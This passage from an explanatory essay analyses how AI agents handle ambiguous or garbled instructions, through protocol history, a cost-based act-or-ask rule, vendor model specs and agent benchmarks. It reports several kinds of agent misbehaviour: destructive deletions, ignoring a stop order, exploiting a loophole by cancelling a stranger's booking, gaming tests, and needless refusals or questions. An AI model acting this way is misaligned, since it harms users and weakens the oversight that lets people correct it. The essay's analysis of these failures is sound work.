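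Correction also has a drawback even when every guess is right. Daly (2023), in *DWIM reference in Lisp In Small Pieces*, quotes a textbook's warning that accepting more forms of expression will "hide the occurrence of errors that would otherwise be easily detected". Each misspelling that DWIM accepts becomes another valid command, so fewer errors produce a message that someone might read.

### Liberal in what you accept

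Designers of protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, have argued about the same choice for decades. Jon Postel, an early Internet architect, wrote in the 1981 specification of TCP, the protocol that carries most Internet traffic: "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". This became known as the robustness principle, or Postel's law. *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* explains that the aim was to let as many different programs as possible work together.

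Postel's rule made sense when specifications were new and vague. An earlier version dates to 1980, according to *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), a statement for the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the design of the Internet's protocols. In that version, the rule immediately follows an acknowledgment that people might interpret the specification differently. Programs based on different readings of the same ambiguous page could still exchange data if each tolerated the other's reading.

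Thomson and Schinazi agree that software should survive defects and attacks, but they object to silently tolerating input that the specification doesn't cover. Their main objection is that, over years, tolerated errors become part of the protocol in practice. When existing programs accept an error, developers release new programs that make it, because those programs work well enough, and other developers must then accept the error too. A new program whose errors are rejected fails at once, so its developers fix it. Thomson and Schinazi regard both arrangements as stable, so a protocol that becomes permissive tends to stay permissive.

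They give an example from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. A program opens a connection by sending a message that can end with a list of optional extensions, in any order. Some widely used servers broke off the connection if the last extension was empty. The specification allowed an empty extension there, so the servers were at fault, but everyone else had to learn about the bug and arrange their messages to avoid it.

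Thomson and Schinazi recommend "virtuous intolerance", in which a program treats an unspecified condition as a fatal error and sends an explanation to whoever caused it. They also describe a case in which strictness went too far, involving BGP, the protocol networks use to tell one another which addresses they can reach. The specification once required a network to reset its connection with a neighbour after receiving an invalid update. But networks often pass on information without checking it, so the neighbour might only have repeated another network's error. Many operators ignored the rule and discarded only the affected route. The specification eventually adopted their practice, with exact instructions for each kind of error.

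BGP's designers had to decide how much of a faulty message to discard, as a home assistant must when a valid request is followed by nonsense. Their solution was lenient, but every network could know in advance how errors would be handled. HTML, the language of web pages, works similarly, and Thomson and Schinazi mention it as a case where flexibility may help because non-experts write the input. A language model's repairs have no such specification, and two models, or the same model on two occasions, may repair a garbled sentence differently.

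The Board's approval of the statement was broad but not unanimous, because some engineers doubted that the advice applied everywhere. The advice depends on somebody being able to update the faulty program, which isn't possible when the fault is a person mumbling at a thermostat. Rejecting the command may teach the person to speak more clearly for a while, but a software update can't fix mumbling.

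#### Recognise first, then act

Security researchers have a further reason to dislike leniency. A later statement of Postel's rule, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Robustness Principle*, already advised programmers to assume that the network was full of malevolent senders. Researchers in language-theoretic security, which treats a program's acceptable inputs as a formal language, are stricter. They want the programmer to define that language exactly, and the program to check the whole input against the definition before acting on any of it. The program should reject any input that doesn't match, without trying to repair it.

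They also recommend keeping the language simple. When two programs interpret the same input differently, an attacker can write a message that one program checks and accepts as harmless but that does damage when the other runs it. For sufficiently complex languages, no general method can determine whether two parsers accept the same inputs. A difference of this kind between PowerShell and the older command line caused the loss of the drive that Herter describes, with no attacker involved.

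This advice does not suit spoken or written requests very well, because nobody can write an exact grammar for everything a person might reasonably say to an assistant. It suits the commands that an agent sends to its tools much better. The agent is a program that can read an error message and try again, and the designers can make the command language as small as they like. For example, a deletion tool could accept only paths inside the current project. That would have stopped most of the home-folder deletions, provided the agent had no other way to delete files. Rocky recommends something similar, along with having agents move files to a recycling folder instead of deleting them.

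Such an agent would follow both halves of Postel's rule by being liberal in what it accepts from people and conservative in what it sends to the shell. The agents that deleted home folders broke the conservative half, although critics of the rule have concentrated on the liberal half.

### The three policies on four instructions

| Instruction | What the person wanted | Literal | Corrective | Strict |
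|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRETTYPRNT | PRETTYPRINT | Error | Correct result | Error |
| `delete *$`, with no backups on the disk | Delete any backups | Deletes nothing | Deletes everything | Deletes nothing |
| `rm -rf / tmp/junk` | Delete one folder | Deletes everything | Deletes one folder | Refuses |
| "Turn the heating down to six" | Six degrees | 6 degrees | 16 degrees | Refuses |

The corrective column shows what happens if the system chooses the repair described above, or the obvious repair where no source describes one. The strict column contains no disasters, but the person has to repeat or rephrase three of the four instructions. Strict reading also depends on someone having anticipated the danger. GNU's programmers wrote a rule for the top folder, and without it the strict entry in the third row would match the literal one.

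Reversibility matters more than the choice of reading in several of these cases. A wrong thermostat setting means a cold evening, and a wrong correction to a function name takes a few keystrokes to fix. A system can therefore repair such instructions freely while refusing to guess about deletions, which are often hard to undo. How sure it should be before acting depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

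### From understanding to safety

Modern language models are far better at guessing what people mean than DWIM was, which has led some people to argue that the whole problem will disappear. On this view a capable system will understand what we meant, so garbled objectives are harmless. The argument needs three premises:

1. The system can infer what the person wanted.
2. It will act on that inference.
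3. The inference is right when it matters.

The first premise is the strongest. Models can answer questions about badly damaged text, and Claude Code recognised a dog's keystrokes as accidental. Defenders add that a system too confused to see that "make people happy" does not mean "drug everyone" would be too confused about the rest of the world to be dangerous. But a system, however capable, cannot recover information it never received, such as the end of "sixteen" when a dishwasher drowns it out.

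Critics have mostly attacked the second premise. They reply that understanding what somebody wants is different from wanting to provide it. A tax lawyer may know exactly what the legislature meant by a rule and still advise a client to rely on its wording. Similarly, a system with a badly written objective could work out what its designers intended, predict that they would be horrified, and continue because its objective gives no weight to their reaction.

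Adding "do what we mean" to the objective does not obviously solve the problem of misspecification. The designers have to build in the disposition to follow that instruction while the system is still too simple to understand it, so they need a workable definition of "what we mean". That definition is itself a specification and can contain errors. A later, much more intelligent version of the system would notice the errors but have no reason to correct them unless the original objective supplied one. The designers also cannot ask the finished system how to build it, since they have to make their choices before it exists.

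This reply concerns a system whose designers write its objective by hand before it becomes intelligent. A language model, by contrast, first learns from human writing how people use words. Developers then reward it for responses that people or other models judge helpful, which depends largely on whether the response does what the user meant. Nobody has to define meaning in code, and the model learns to act on its understanding long before it is powerful enough for an error to be catastrophic. For example, an assistant asked "Can you open this file?" opens the file, although "yes" would be a complete answer.

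The counter-reply refutes the idea that a machine must take every word literally because its builders could program nothing else. It also shows that designers can produce a useful disposition without a theory of meaning. It does not show that understanding alone produces that disposition. Training has to produce it, and training rewards whatever the judges or tests accept, which may differ slightly from what the user wanted. The model that wrote "let's hack" before looking for weaknesses in its tests was not confused about what a programming task is for. Shah and colleagues' agent kept its abilities in a new situation but used them to pursue the wrong goal. The second premise therefore has to be checked for each system and kind of task. It is probably most reliable for everyday requests, which resemble the training examples, and least reliable where a system can pass a test without doing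 the work.

The third premise can fail even if the first two hold. A system that reads 990 of 1,000 doubtful instructions correctly is 99% accurate, but the ten it misreads could be the only ten that concern deletions or payments. There is some reason to expect more errors on such instructions. A corrective reader favors what people usually want, as DWIM did with its list of frequently used functions. Drastic instructions are usually rare, so they are among the requests it handles worst.

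A designer can reduce this problem by having the system consider several possible intentions instead of settling on one. Inverse reward design, for example, treats a written reward function as evidence about the intended one. This helps only if the possibilities the system considers include what the person wanted.

The deletions of home folders point to an unstated fourth premise in the argument, that the system will carry out its inference without error. Opus 5 seems to have inferred correctly that the developer wanted a backup, and it started making one, but it made an error about the contents of a folder. Guillemot's agent had just established that the home folder was off limits. Better knowledge of the shell might have prevented both losses, whereas a better understanding of the request would not have.

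### Honest misreadings and loopholes

The argument from understanding has also often been weakened by treating all unwanted readings as one problem. Suppose English parents tell their daughter and a German exchange student to be home by half eleven, meaning 11:30. The student comes home at 10:30 because the matching German phrase, "halb elf", means 10:30. The daughter comes home at 11:25, says hello and goes out again at 11:35. The student misread the instruction, whereas the daughter understood it and used a gap in the wording.

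Further explanation helps the student, who only needs to hear "11:30", but it may work badly on the daughter. If her parents add that she must then stay in, she can invite her friends over, and each new condition gives her more wording to exploit. To stop evading the rule, she has to care about its purpose.

One can start by asking the AI system separately what the user wanted. A wrong answer suggests that it misread the request. If it answers correctly but still took the wrong action, it either exploited a loophole or botched the execution, and it helps to check whether the action advanced something the system was pursuing. Cancelling a stranger's reservation moved the gym-booking agent's user up the waitlist, so a loophole is a reasonable description. Deleting a home folder brought the coding agents no closer to finishing anything, which fits Sottiaux's description of the GPT-5.6 deletions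 as "an honest mistake", although that description comes from the company.

The method is limited because a model's answer to a separate question may not reflect what determined its action, and because some systems don't represent the user's intentions at all. For example, the controller that Slugs built blocked the other robot. The effect was the same as deliberate evasion, but the software had only a formula and didn't represent what the engineers wanted.

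Having someone repeat an instruction back to the person who gave it is a common safeguard, but it catches only some of these errors. When the exchange student repeats "home by 10:30", the parents have a chance to object. The daughter will correctly repeat "home by 11:30", and an agent that has found a loophole will also repeat its instruction correctly. An agent that is about to write the wrong path will describe the task correctly too, because it hasn't made the error yet.

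## When to act, ask or do nothing

How sure a system should be before it acts on a doubtful instruction depends on how much the user gains if its reading is right and loses if it is wrong. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete "the old report" from a folder that holds reports from 2023 and 2024, and the agent is 95% sure that the user means the 2023 one. Deleting the right report saves the user one minute, but if the agent deletes the wrong one, the user has to spend 100 minutes writing it again.

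Let p be the probability that the agent has read the instruction correctly, G the gain if it has, and L the loss if it hasn't. On average, acting is worth

pG − (1 − p)L

and doing nothing is worth zero. Acting is therefore better only if pG is larger than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (L + G)

In the example, acting is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05 minutes on average. The agent should leave both files alone, even though its guess is right 19 times out of 20, because it would have to be more than 100/101 (about 99%) sure for acting to be worthwhile. If a wrong guess lost only one minute, the threshold would be 50% and acting would be worth 0.9 minutes on average.

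The same p can cover accidental input, since a sound may not have been an instruction at all. If half of a smart speaker's activations are accidental, it can still reasonably switch on a lamp, because doing so by mistake does little harm, but it should not send a message on the same evidence.

### A rule from pattern recognition

Engineers who built machines to recognise patterns, such as printed characters, faced this choice decades ago. The machine could name the character or reject it and leave it to a person. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding which patterns to reject, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the version based on costs. The machine accepts its most probable answer only if the probability is at least 1 − t, where

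t = (R − C) / (E − C)

and C, R and E are the costs of a correct answer, a rejection and an error. A gain is a negative cost, so for the agent C is −G, R is zero and E is L. That makes t equal to G/(L + G), and 1 − t is L/(L + G), the threshold derived above.

Chow also showed that one can calculate the error rate from the share of cases the machine rejects at each threshold. Suppose lowering the threshold from 95% to 94% makes an assistant accept 200 more instructions out of 10,000. The assistant has a 5% to 6% chance of misreading each of them, so the change adds 10 to 12 errors. Adding up the errors from each such step gives the total, without anyone having to check what users meant. The calculation is only as accurate as the assistant's probabilities.

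### What a question is worth

The agent could also ask, "Delete the 2023 report?" If the user takes six seconds (0.1 minutes) to read and answer, and always answers correctly, asking prevents every wrong deletion and has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.85 minutes. That is far better than acting at once, and better than doing nothing.

Real users sometimes say yes without reading the question. If e is the share of wrong readings that they confirm anyway, and c is the cost of asking, then asking is worth

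pG − (1 − p)eL − c

With e at 20%, this comes to 0.95 − 1 − 0.1 = −0.15 minutes, so the agent would do better to ignore the request. Asking stops being worthwhile once users confirm more than 17% of wrong readings.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. A yes from this user raises the probability that the reading is right from 95% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2), or 98.96%. This is below the 99.01% threshold, so the agent still shouldn't delete the file. A question is useful only if one of the possible answers would change what the system does, and here the agent should keep the file whether the user says yes or no.

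When users do answer reliably, asking is better than doing nothing if p is above c/G, and better than acting at once if p is below 1 − c/L. The following table gives the best choice for different losses when the gain is one minute and the question takes six seconds.

| Cost of a misreading | Do nothing | Ask | Act without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | p below 10% | 10% to 99.9% | above 99.9% |
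| 10 minutes | p below 10% | 10% to 99% | above 99% |
| 1 minute | p below 10% | 10% to 90% | above 90% |
| 6 seconds | p below 9% | never | above 9% |

An agent that can ask for clarification needs to be more certain before acting alone than one that can't, because it has a better alternative than doing nothing. But it should never ask if a misreading would do no more harm than the question itself.

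### Confirmations that are hard to give by accident

e has to be measured in cases where the system is wrong, and confirmations are often least reliable in those cases. In Portland, for example, the Echo picked up both a command and its confirmation from background talk. A designer who measures how often attentive users say yes by mistake will probably get a figure for e that is much too low.

Sending the question through a separate channel makes it less likely that one cause will produce both errors. Suppose showing the file's name and date on the user's phone reduces e from 20% to 1%. Asking is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.80 minutes. Even if the user needs 18 seconds to find the phone and reply, asking is worth 0.60 minutes. A separate channel can also lose good instructions, because the phone may be in another room. If a tenth of correct readings never got a reply, the value of asking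 the six-second question would fall from 0.80 to about 0.70 minutes.

The other option is to require a reply that is unlikely to occur by chance. People often say "yes" without thinking, or to someone else, but they rarely say "2023". The agent could therefore ask "Which year?" instead of "Delete the 2023 report?" A distracted user can't answer that with "yes", and the agent can compare the reply with its own interpretation of the request. If it had picked the wrong file, it would also learn which one the user meant, so the user would still save the minute.

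Neither method helps if a user is sure that the 2023 report is obsolete but a colleague still needs it. The user's belief is a mistake in Reason's sense, and the user will confirm the request through any channel.

### Making errors cheaper

Designers can also change the right choice by reducing L. Suppose the agent moves files to a recycling folder, and the user can restore a file in two minutes. The threshold for acting then falls from 99% to 67%. At p = 0.95, acting at once is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85 minutes, the same as asking a perfectly reliable question, and the user doesn't have to answer anything.

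An agent can reduce the loss from a mistake by showing a preview before it acts. It can draft an email without sending it, or list the files a command would delete. If the draft or list is wrong, the user loses only the time spent reading it. Previews can also catch errors that repeating the instruction would miss. If an agent is about to delete a home folder by mistake, the user would see their photographs in the list. The list has to come from the command that will run, because the faulty path may not appear in a fresh description of what the agent plans to do.

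Backups lower L only if the agent can't destroy them too. In *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, Lambert (2026) cites a company founder's report that in April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus deleted the production database and all its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. Anyone counting on those backups would have put L much too low. Being able to interrupt an agent is also an unreliable safeguard. Lambert reports that in February 2026 an agent used by Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, began deleting emails in bulk and continued after Yue told it to stop.

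Lambert explains that "the control and the actor live in the same location". A sentence in the prompt that forbids deletions competes with everything the model learned in training, and it may disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. For a personal assistant that can change a spending log and private notes, Lambert put the checks in the harness instead, where ordinary code can block an action whatever the model has concluded about the instruction.

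Permissions are useful for the same reason. If an agent has access to only one project folder, the most it can destroy is that folder, even if its estimate of p is badly wrong. This is slightly less convenient for the user, since the agent can't help with files elsewhere until somebody gives it access.

### Where p and L come from

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p, the probability that the system's reading is right. A system is calibrated if, for example, about 95% of the readings to which it assigns a probability of 95% are correct. If an overconfident agent estimates p at 99.5% when the true figure is 97%, and L is 100, it calculates an average gain of about half a minute from acting, but the user actually loses about two minutes on average. If L is 1, the same error doesn't affect the decision, because both figures are far above the threshold of 50%. Errors in p therefore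 do the most harm when a misreading would waste the most time.

Misreadings of destructive requests are also hard to detect. To show with 95% confidence that an agent reads some kind of instruction correctly more than 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 correct readings in a row. Designers can collect 300 requests to play music in an afternoon, but requests to delete a company's records are probably rarer.

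*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate rejection threshold for each class, which gave better results on remote-sensing images. An assistant could require more certainty for commands it tends to misjudge. This needs data on each command, so it is least practical for drastic ones.

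L is often harder to estimate than p, because an agent can't see what a file is worth to its owner. The agent should use the average loss over everything the file might be, and a few very bad possibilities can account for most of that average. If nine files in ten would take a minute to replace and the tenth would take 1,000 minutes, the average is about 100 minutes. An agent that assumed the file was typical would estimate the loss at one minute and delete far too readily.

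The agent can often do better by checking first. Suppose that looking for another copy takes less than a second (0.01 minutes) and shows whether the file is replaceable. The agent can then delete the replaceable files and ask only about the others. With p at 95%, this policy is worth 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.85 − 0.01 = 0.885 minutes, slightly more than asking every time, and the agent asks a tenth as many questions.

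Asking fewer questions may also keep e low, an effect the formula leaves out because it treats e as fixed. When an agent is right 95% of the time, the correct reply to 19 of every 20 questions is yes, and people are likely to start saying yes out of habit. Each unnecessary question about a six-second error may then raise e for the question about a 100-minute error. In the example, raising e from zero to 20% would remove all the benefit of asking. Designers should therefore judge a question partly by how it affects people's answers to later questions.

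### When doing nothing does harm

The rule also sets the value of doing nothing at zero, which suits a file nobody needs to delete today but not an emergency. If ignoring a genuine request does harm N, the threshold becomes

p > L / (L + G + N)

because acting on a correct reading now prevents that harm as well. Suppose an assistant hears something like "call an ambulance". If a needless call costs 10 units, a successful one gains 1, and ignoring a real emergency costs 1,000, the threshold is about 1%. The assistant should call even if it has probably misheard, although with 100 million such devices somebody would have to count the cost to the ambulance service too.

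Asking may not help here, because a person who has collapsed can't reply. Any system that asks needs a rule for what to do when no one answers, and no single default suits every command. Interlisp's DWIM went ahead if the programmer didn't answer, which was sensible for a spelling correction that could be undone. Going ahead would also be right for calling an ambulance, but not for a permanent deletion.

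Agents on long jobs face a less dramatic version of this problem. If an agent stops at midnight to ask a question and the user needs the work by eight, waiting for the answer may make the work too late to be useful. The agent can reduce the delay by continuing with parts that don't depend on the answer, or by working on a copy. It is better to ask before starting a change than to stop halfway through, because a partly moved database, for example, may be worse than either the old one or the new one.

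### What developers tell their models

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists for writing these documents, so companies have had to work out for themselves what to say about unclear instructions. They generally address the quantities in the rule without giving numbers.

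#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It tells the model to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This is close to testing whether the user's answer would change the action. OpenAI also wants extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file, where L is high. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, says agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

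OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists faithfulness to human intent among five core values. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and cover every reading of an ambiguous question if possible. It should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative when needed. Covering every reading works well for questions, since two short answers may be less trouble for the user than an exchange about which one they wanted, but it doesn't work for requests to delete something.

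OpenAI is stricter than the rule in one respect. It warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If p is high enough, the rule would let a home assistant that hears "six" silently set the heating to sixteen. OpenAI wants GPT to raise such doubts and leave the decision to the user. The rule could accommodate this by adding a penalty for overriding someone's words, but it provides no way to choose the size of that penalty.

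The new version also tells GPT to "treat the side effects of its actions as real", even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly says otherwise. The rule supports this because a simulation removes the real good of a correct reading as well as the real harm of a misreading. G and L shrink by the same factor, so the threshold doesn't change. A model that discounted only the harm would act too readily whenever it mistook a real task for a test. Mowshowitz finds it odd that OpenAI mentions only side effects and suggests covering all effects, which would fit the calculation better.

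OpenAI has also moved the instruction to control and communicate side effects from the root level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to a level where users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change. One argument for it is that users usually know better than the model how much their files matter, but this argument is weaker when somebody else would bear the loss.

#### Anthropic

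Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic compares the model it wants to a person who has good values and is also extremely good at their job. It asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, Anthropic suggests that Claude pose its question while continuing to work, or make choices that are easy to reverse. It also asks Claude to be especially cautious with destructive actions, because the moment before one is usually when pausing for confirmation is most worth the delay.

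This is roughly the rule put into words. It has Claude weigh the drawbacks of asking, prefer actions with a low L, and save interruptions for actions with a high L. But it relies on Claude to recognise that an action is destructive, and a coding agent failed to do that when it mistook the user's own folder for a temporary one. An agent that has made that mistake sees no reason to pause.

#### Microsoft

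Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide the development of the company's models from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. In the formula, this means that no gain is large enough to justify breaking a rule, however sure the model is of what the user wants. This approach will sometimes miss a harmless opportunity, but it doesn't depend on the model's estimate of p.

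Microsoft also bars its models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. Both rules could limit the damage when a model misreads an instruction. If it starts to delete the wrong file, a person reading its reasoning may notice the mistake and stop it before it deletes the rest of the folder, though neither rule helps much if the deletion takes only a few seconds.

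#### Guidance and behaviour

Models don't always follow these documents. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on 2,360 prompts based on the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It found consistent gaps between each of these three companies' guidelines and the behaviour of its models, even when one of the company's own models was the judge. In its own tests, OpenAI put overall compliance with the Model Spec at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

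Those percentages suggest how much an imperfectly followed instruction might be worth, although they cover everything from tone to safety and so don't show how often a model asks when it should. If an agent asked about the old report 89% of the time and deleted it without asking the other 11%, the average value would fall from 0.85 minutes to 0.31. A harness that blocked every deletion until the user replied would keep the full 0.85 minutes, provided the user read the question.

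## How agents handle defective instructions in tests

Researchers test agents on defective instructions in two main ways. In some tests, they leave enough information for the agent to finish the task and measure how often it does. In others, they remove or change something essential, so the agent should stop or ask. An agent that always guesses can do fairly well on the first kind of test but will do badly on the second.

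### Finishing the task despite noise

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *AgentNoiseBench*. They studied logs of people using agents to find kinds of noise that were both common and damaging, then added those kinds of noise to existing tests while keeping every task solvable. On τ²-bench, where agents deal with simulated customers, GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 without noise, 0.72 with noise in the customer's messages, and 0.61 with noise in its tool results. Across 24 models and all the tests, accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%.

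"User noise" here refers to messages that are ambiguous, contradict one another, include irrelevant details, drift off topic, or probe the limits of what the agent knows. It does not refer to garbled or accidental text. Contradictions did the most damage, while ambiguity did little. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can use general knowledge to interpret loose wording, but when a tool fails, the model lacks facts it can't get elsewhere.

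The researchers took the types of noise from real logs but had a language model write the examples. They tuned that model's instructions to lower the performance of a reference agent, OpenAI's o3, as much as possible, so the results may exaggerate the effect of ordinary noise. Oddly, user noise lowered o3's score on τ²-bench only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.68.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that models that reason at length before answering are mostly less robust than others, because they often treat noise as meaningful and build an argument around it. In the published scores for user noise, however, the reasoning models held up slightly better. On τ²-bench, they kept 90% of their noise-free score as a group, compared with 88% for the other models. On VitaBench, which also simulates users, the figures were 83% and 79%. Reasoning may sometimes lead a model to misinterpret noise, but it doesn't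 seem to have made these models worse overall at coping with confusing users.

### Knowing when to stop

For the second kind of test, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in *AGENTABSTAIN*. Both tasks in a pair use the same simulated environment, such as a mailbox or a bank account, but one has a single defect. To get a pair right, the agent has to carry out the sound task and either refuse the defective one or ask about it. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25% right.

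None of the 17 models got both tasks right in as many as 60% of the pairs. These are seven of them:

| Model | Sound tasks handled correctly | Defective tasks handled correctly | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 65% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 79% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 66% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 61% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 70% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 44% | 40% |
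| GPT-4o | 82% | 45% | 33% |

Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the defective tasks than on the sound ones. On average, the models got 51% of pairs right when a request lacked a necessary detail, 39% when it used an ambiguous verb, and 33% when it contained conflicting demands.

Contradictory instructions were the hardest wording defect for agents in both studies, but the results for ambiguous ones differed. Ambiguity did little harm in AgentNoiseBench, which counts a correct guess as success, whereas AgentAbstain counts any guess as failure, even one that matches what the user wanted.

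Under the decision rule for acting or asking, an agent should be more cautious when a wrong action would do more harm, but the models showed little sign of this. They correctly held back on 58.5% of the defective tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email, and on 61.8% of those that only required a report. On tasks where the defect became apparent only during the work, the agent had already seen the evidence in 74% of the failures and went ahead anyway.

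GPT-5.4, one of the tested models, also judged the replies, which could have biased the scores in its favour. The risk is smaller for tasks that involved changing something, because the agent's record of tool calls also had to show that it had held back from making the change. In 17.8% of the runs on defective tasks, the agent did nothing harmful but never told the user why it had stopped, and these runs counted as failures. If they had counted as successes, the best model would have got 74.7% of pairs right.

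#### A request with words missing

In one case close to a garbled instruction, the request was missing the sender's name. It began "Find the email from about Noah Patel's birth details", and several emails in the mailbox could fit. Gemini 3 Flash forwarded one of them and saved a chart record without asking. The broken grammar showed that something was missing, whereas an error that turns "sixteen" into "six" leaves the sentence grammatical.

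The same model received a request for records that were "both marked resolved and not marked resolved". It searched 35 times, then presented one resolved record and one unresolved record as if they met the request.

In another task, which resembles a numerical typo, a user asked for a transfer of $5,000,000 from a personal account that held $4,825.33. GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all read the balance and tried to send the money anyway, and only the lack of funds stopped them. Liu and colleagues call this "accidental safety". A test that checked only the final balance would have scored all three models as cautious.

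Annotators chose these cases because each illustrates a different kind of failure, so the cases don't show how common any of them is.

### Needless questions

Agents also stop when they should act. In one task with no defect, the user had supplied the order number, but Opus 4.7 asked for the customer's account ID instead of proceeding. In another, a record had the status "disputed" next to a field indicating it was not disputed. The designers meant this to describe a dispute that was over, and nine of eleven models carried on. Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi refused, which counts as an error in the test, although a careful clerk might well ask about a record that appears to contradict itself.

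Opus 4.7 stopped on 18.8% of the sound tasks, compared with 5.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Such errors would matter more in ordinary use than in the test, where half of all tasks are defective. If only 10 of every 1,000 requests were defective, Opus would stop on about 8 of those and about 186 of the 990 sound ones at the rates in the test, so 96% of its interruptions would be needless. The true figure is probably lower, because each sound task in the test is nearly identical to a defective one, and everyday requests should be easier to tell apart.

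#### Telling a model to be careful

Liu and colleagues added a paragraph to the prompt instructing the agent to check each request and never guess missing details. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 40.1% to 62.9% of pairs, higher than any model had scored without the paragraph. Opus 4.7's score fell from 59.1% to 51.2%. With the added paragraph, Opus caught 92.9% of the defective tasks but also stopped on 40.7% of the sound ones.

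To explain the difference, they separated how readily a model acts from how well it distinguishes sound requests from defective ones. They measured the second with a formula from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of defective tasks on which the model stops, and F is the share of sound tasks on which it stops. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that stops equally often on both kinds of task has a d′ of zero. The added paragraph barely changed Opus's d′, from 1.73 to 1.77, so it mostly made the model stop more often on both kinds of task. Gemini 3 Flash's d′ rose from 1.49 to 1.90, so that model also became better at telling the two kinds apart.

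Part of that gain may not carry over to other settings, because the researchers wrote the paragraph with their own list of defects in mind. A single sentence that only allowed the agent to ask or decline was a fairer test. It still raised Gemini 3 Flash's score to 55.6%, but it lowered Opus's to 55.5%. A developer who adds such a sentence should therefore measure how often the agent stops when a request has no defects.

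### How often agents ask

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested whether agents can recognise an incomplete request. Matsnev made half of the tasks incomplete by removing details such as colour or material from shopping requests, and the object or its destination from household tasks, which left instructions like "put a mug somewhere". These requests still read normally, so they are underspecified rather than garbled. Matsnev prompted every agent to seek clarification if important details were missing.

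With the ordinary prompt, the agent reports one confidence score with each action. A low score could mean that the task is difficult or that the request is unclear, but only an unclear request is a reason to ask the user. Matsnev's version adds a separate score for how unclear the request is, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing). If this score is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask the user.

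The table shows how often each model asked on the shopping tasks. The figures for complete requests follow from the precision, recall and accuracy that Matsnev reports.

| Model | Incomplete requests, one score | Complete requests, one score | Incomplete requests, separate score | Complete requests, separate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 9% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 10% | 62% | 70% | 58% |
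| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 19% | 83% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 6% | 57% | 51% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% | 79% | 26% | 84% |

With a single score, four of the five models asked more often about complete requests than about incomplete ones. This may be because a complete request sets more conditions. An agent that can't find a black leather bag at the right price may ask for help, while one looking for any bag buys the first it sees. If so, the agents asked because the search was hard. The separate score is supposed to prevent them from confusing a hard search with an incomplete request.

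The separate score greatly helped DeepSeek and GLM-4.7. With it, Qwen asked about complete and incomplete requests equally often, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS still asked more often about the complete ones.

The method worked better on household tasks. GPT-5.1 asked questions on 48% of the incomplete requests, up from 26%, and 94% of the requests it asked about were incomplete. DeepSeek had already asked questions on 90% of the incomplete requests. The separate score raised this to 93%, but DeepSeek also asked needless questions on 66% of the complete requests, up from 39%, and its success rate fell from 54% to 23%.

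The average success rate across all models and tests fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev attributes the fall to the extra work of assessing the request, because some agents spent most of their reasoning debating whether the request was complete. A fall this small could also be due to chance, since each agent attempted each set of about 100 tasks only once.

### Whether the questions are useful

Matsnev recorded whether an agent asked a question, but not what it asked. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) examined the questions themselves. They told eleven coding agents to ask whenever an instruction was unclear, so the test provides little evidence of whether the agents would have asked without being told. The tasks were 750 programming problems, each in three defective versions, one without the goal, one without a constraint, and one with a vague term in place of a precise one.

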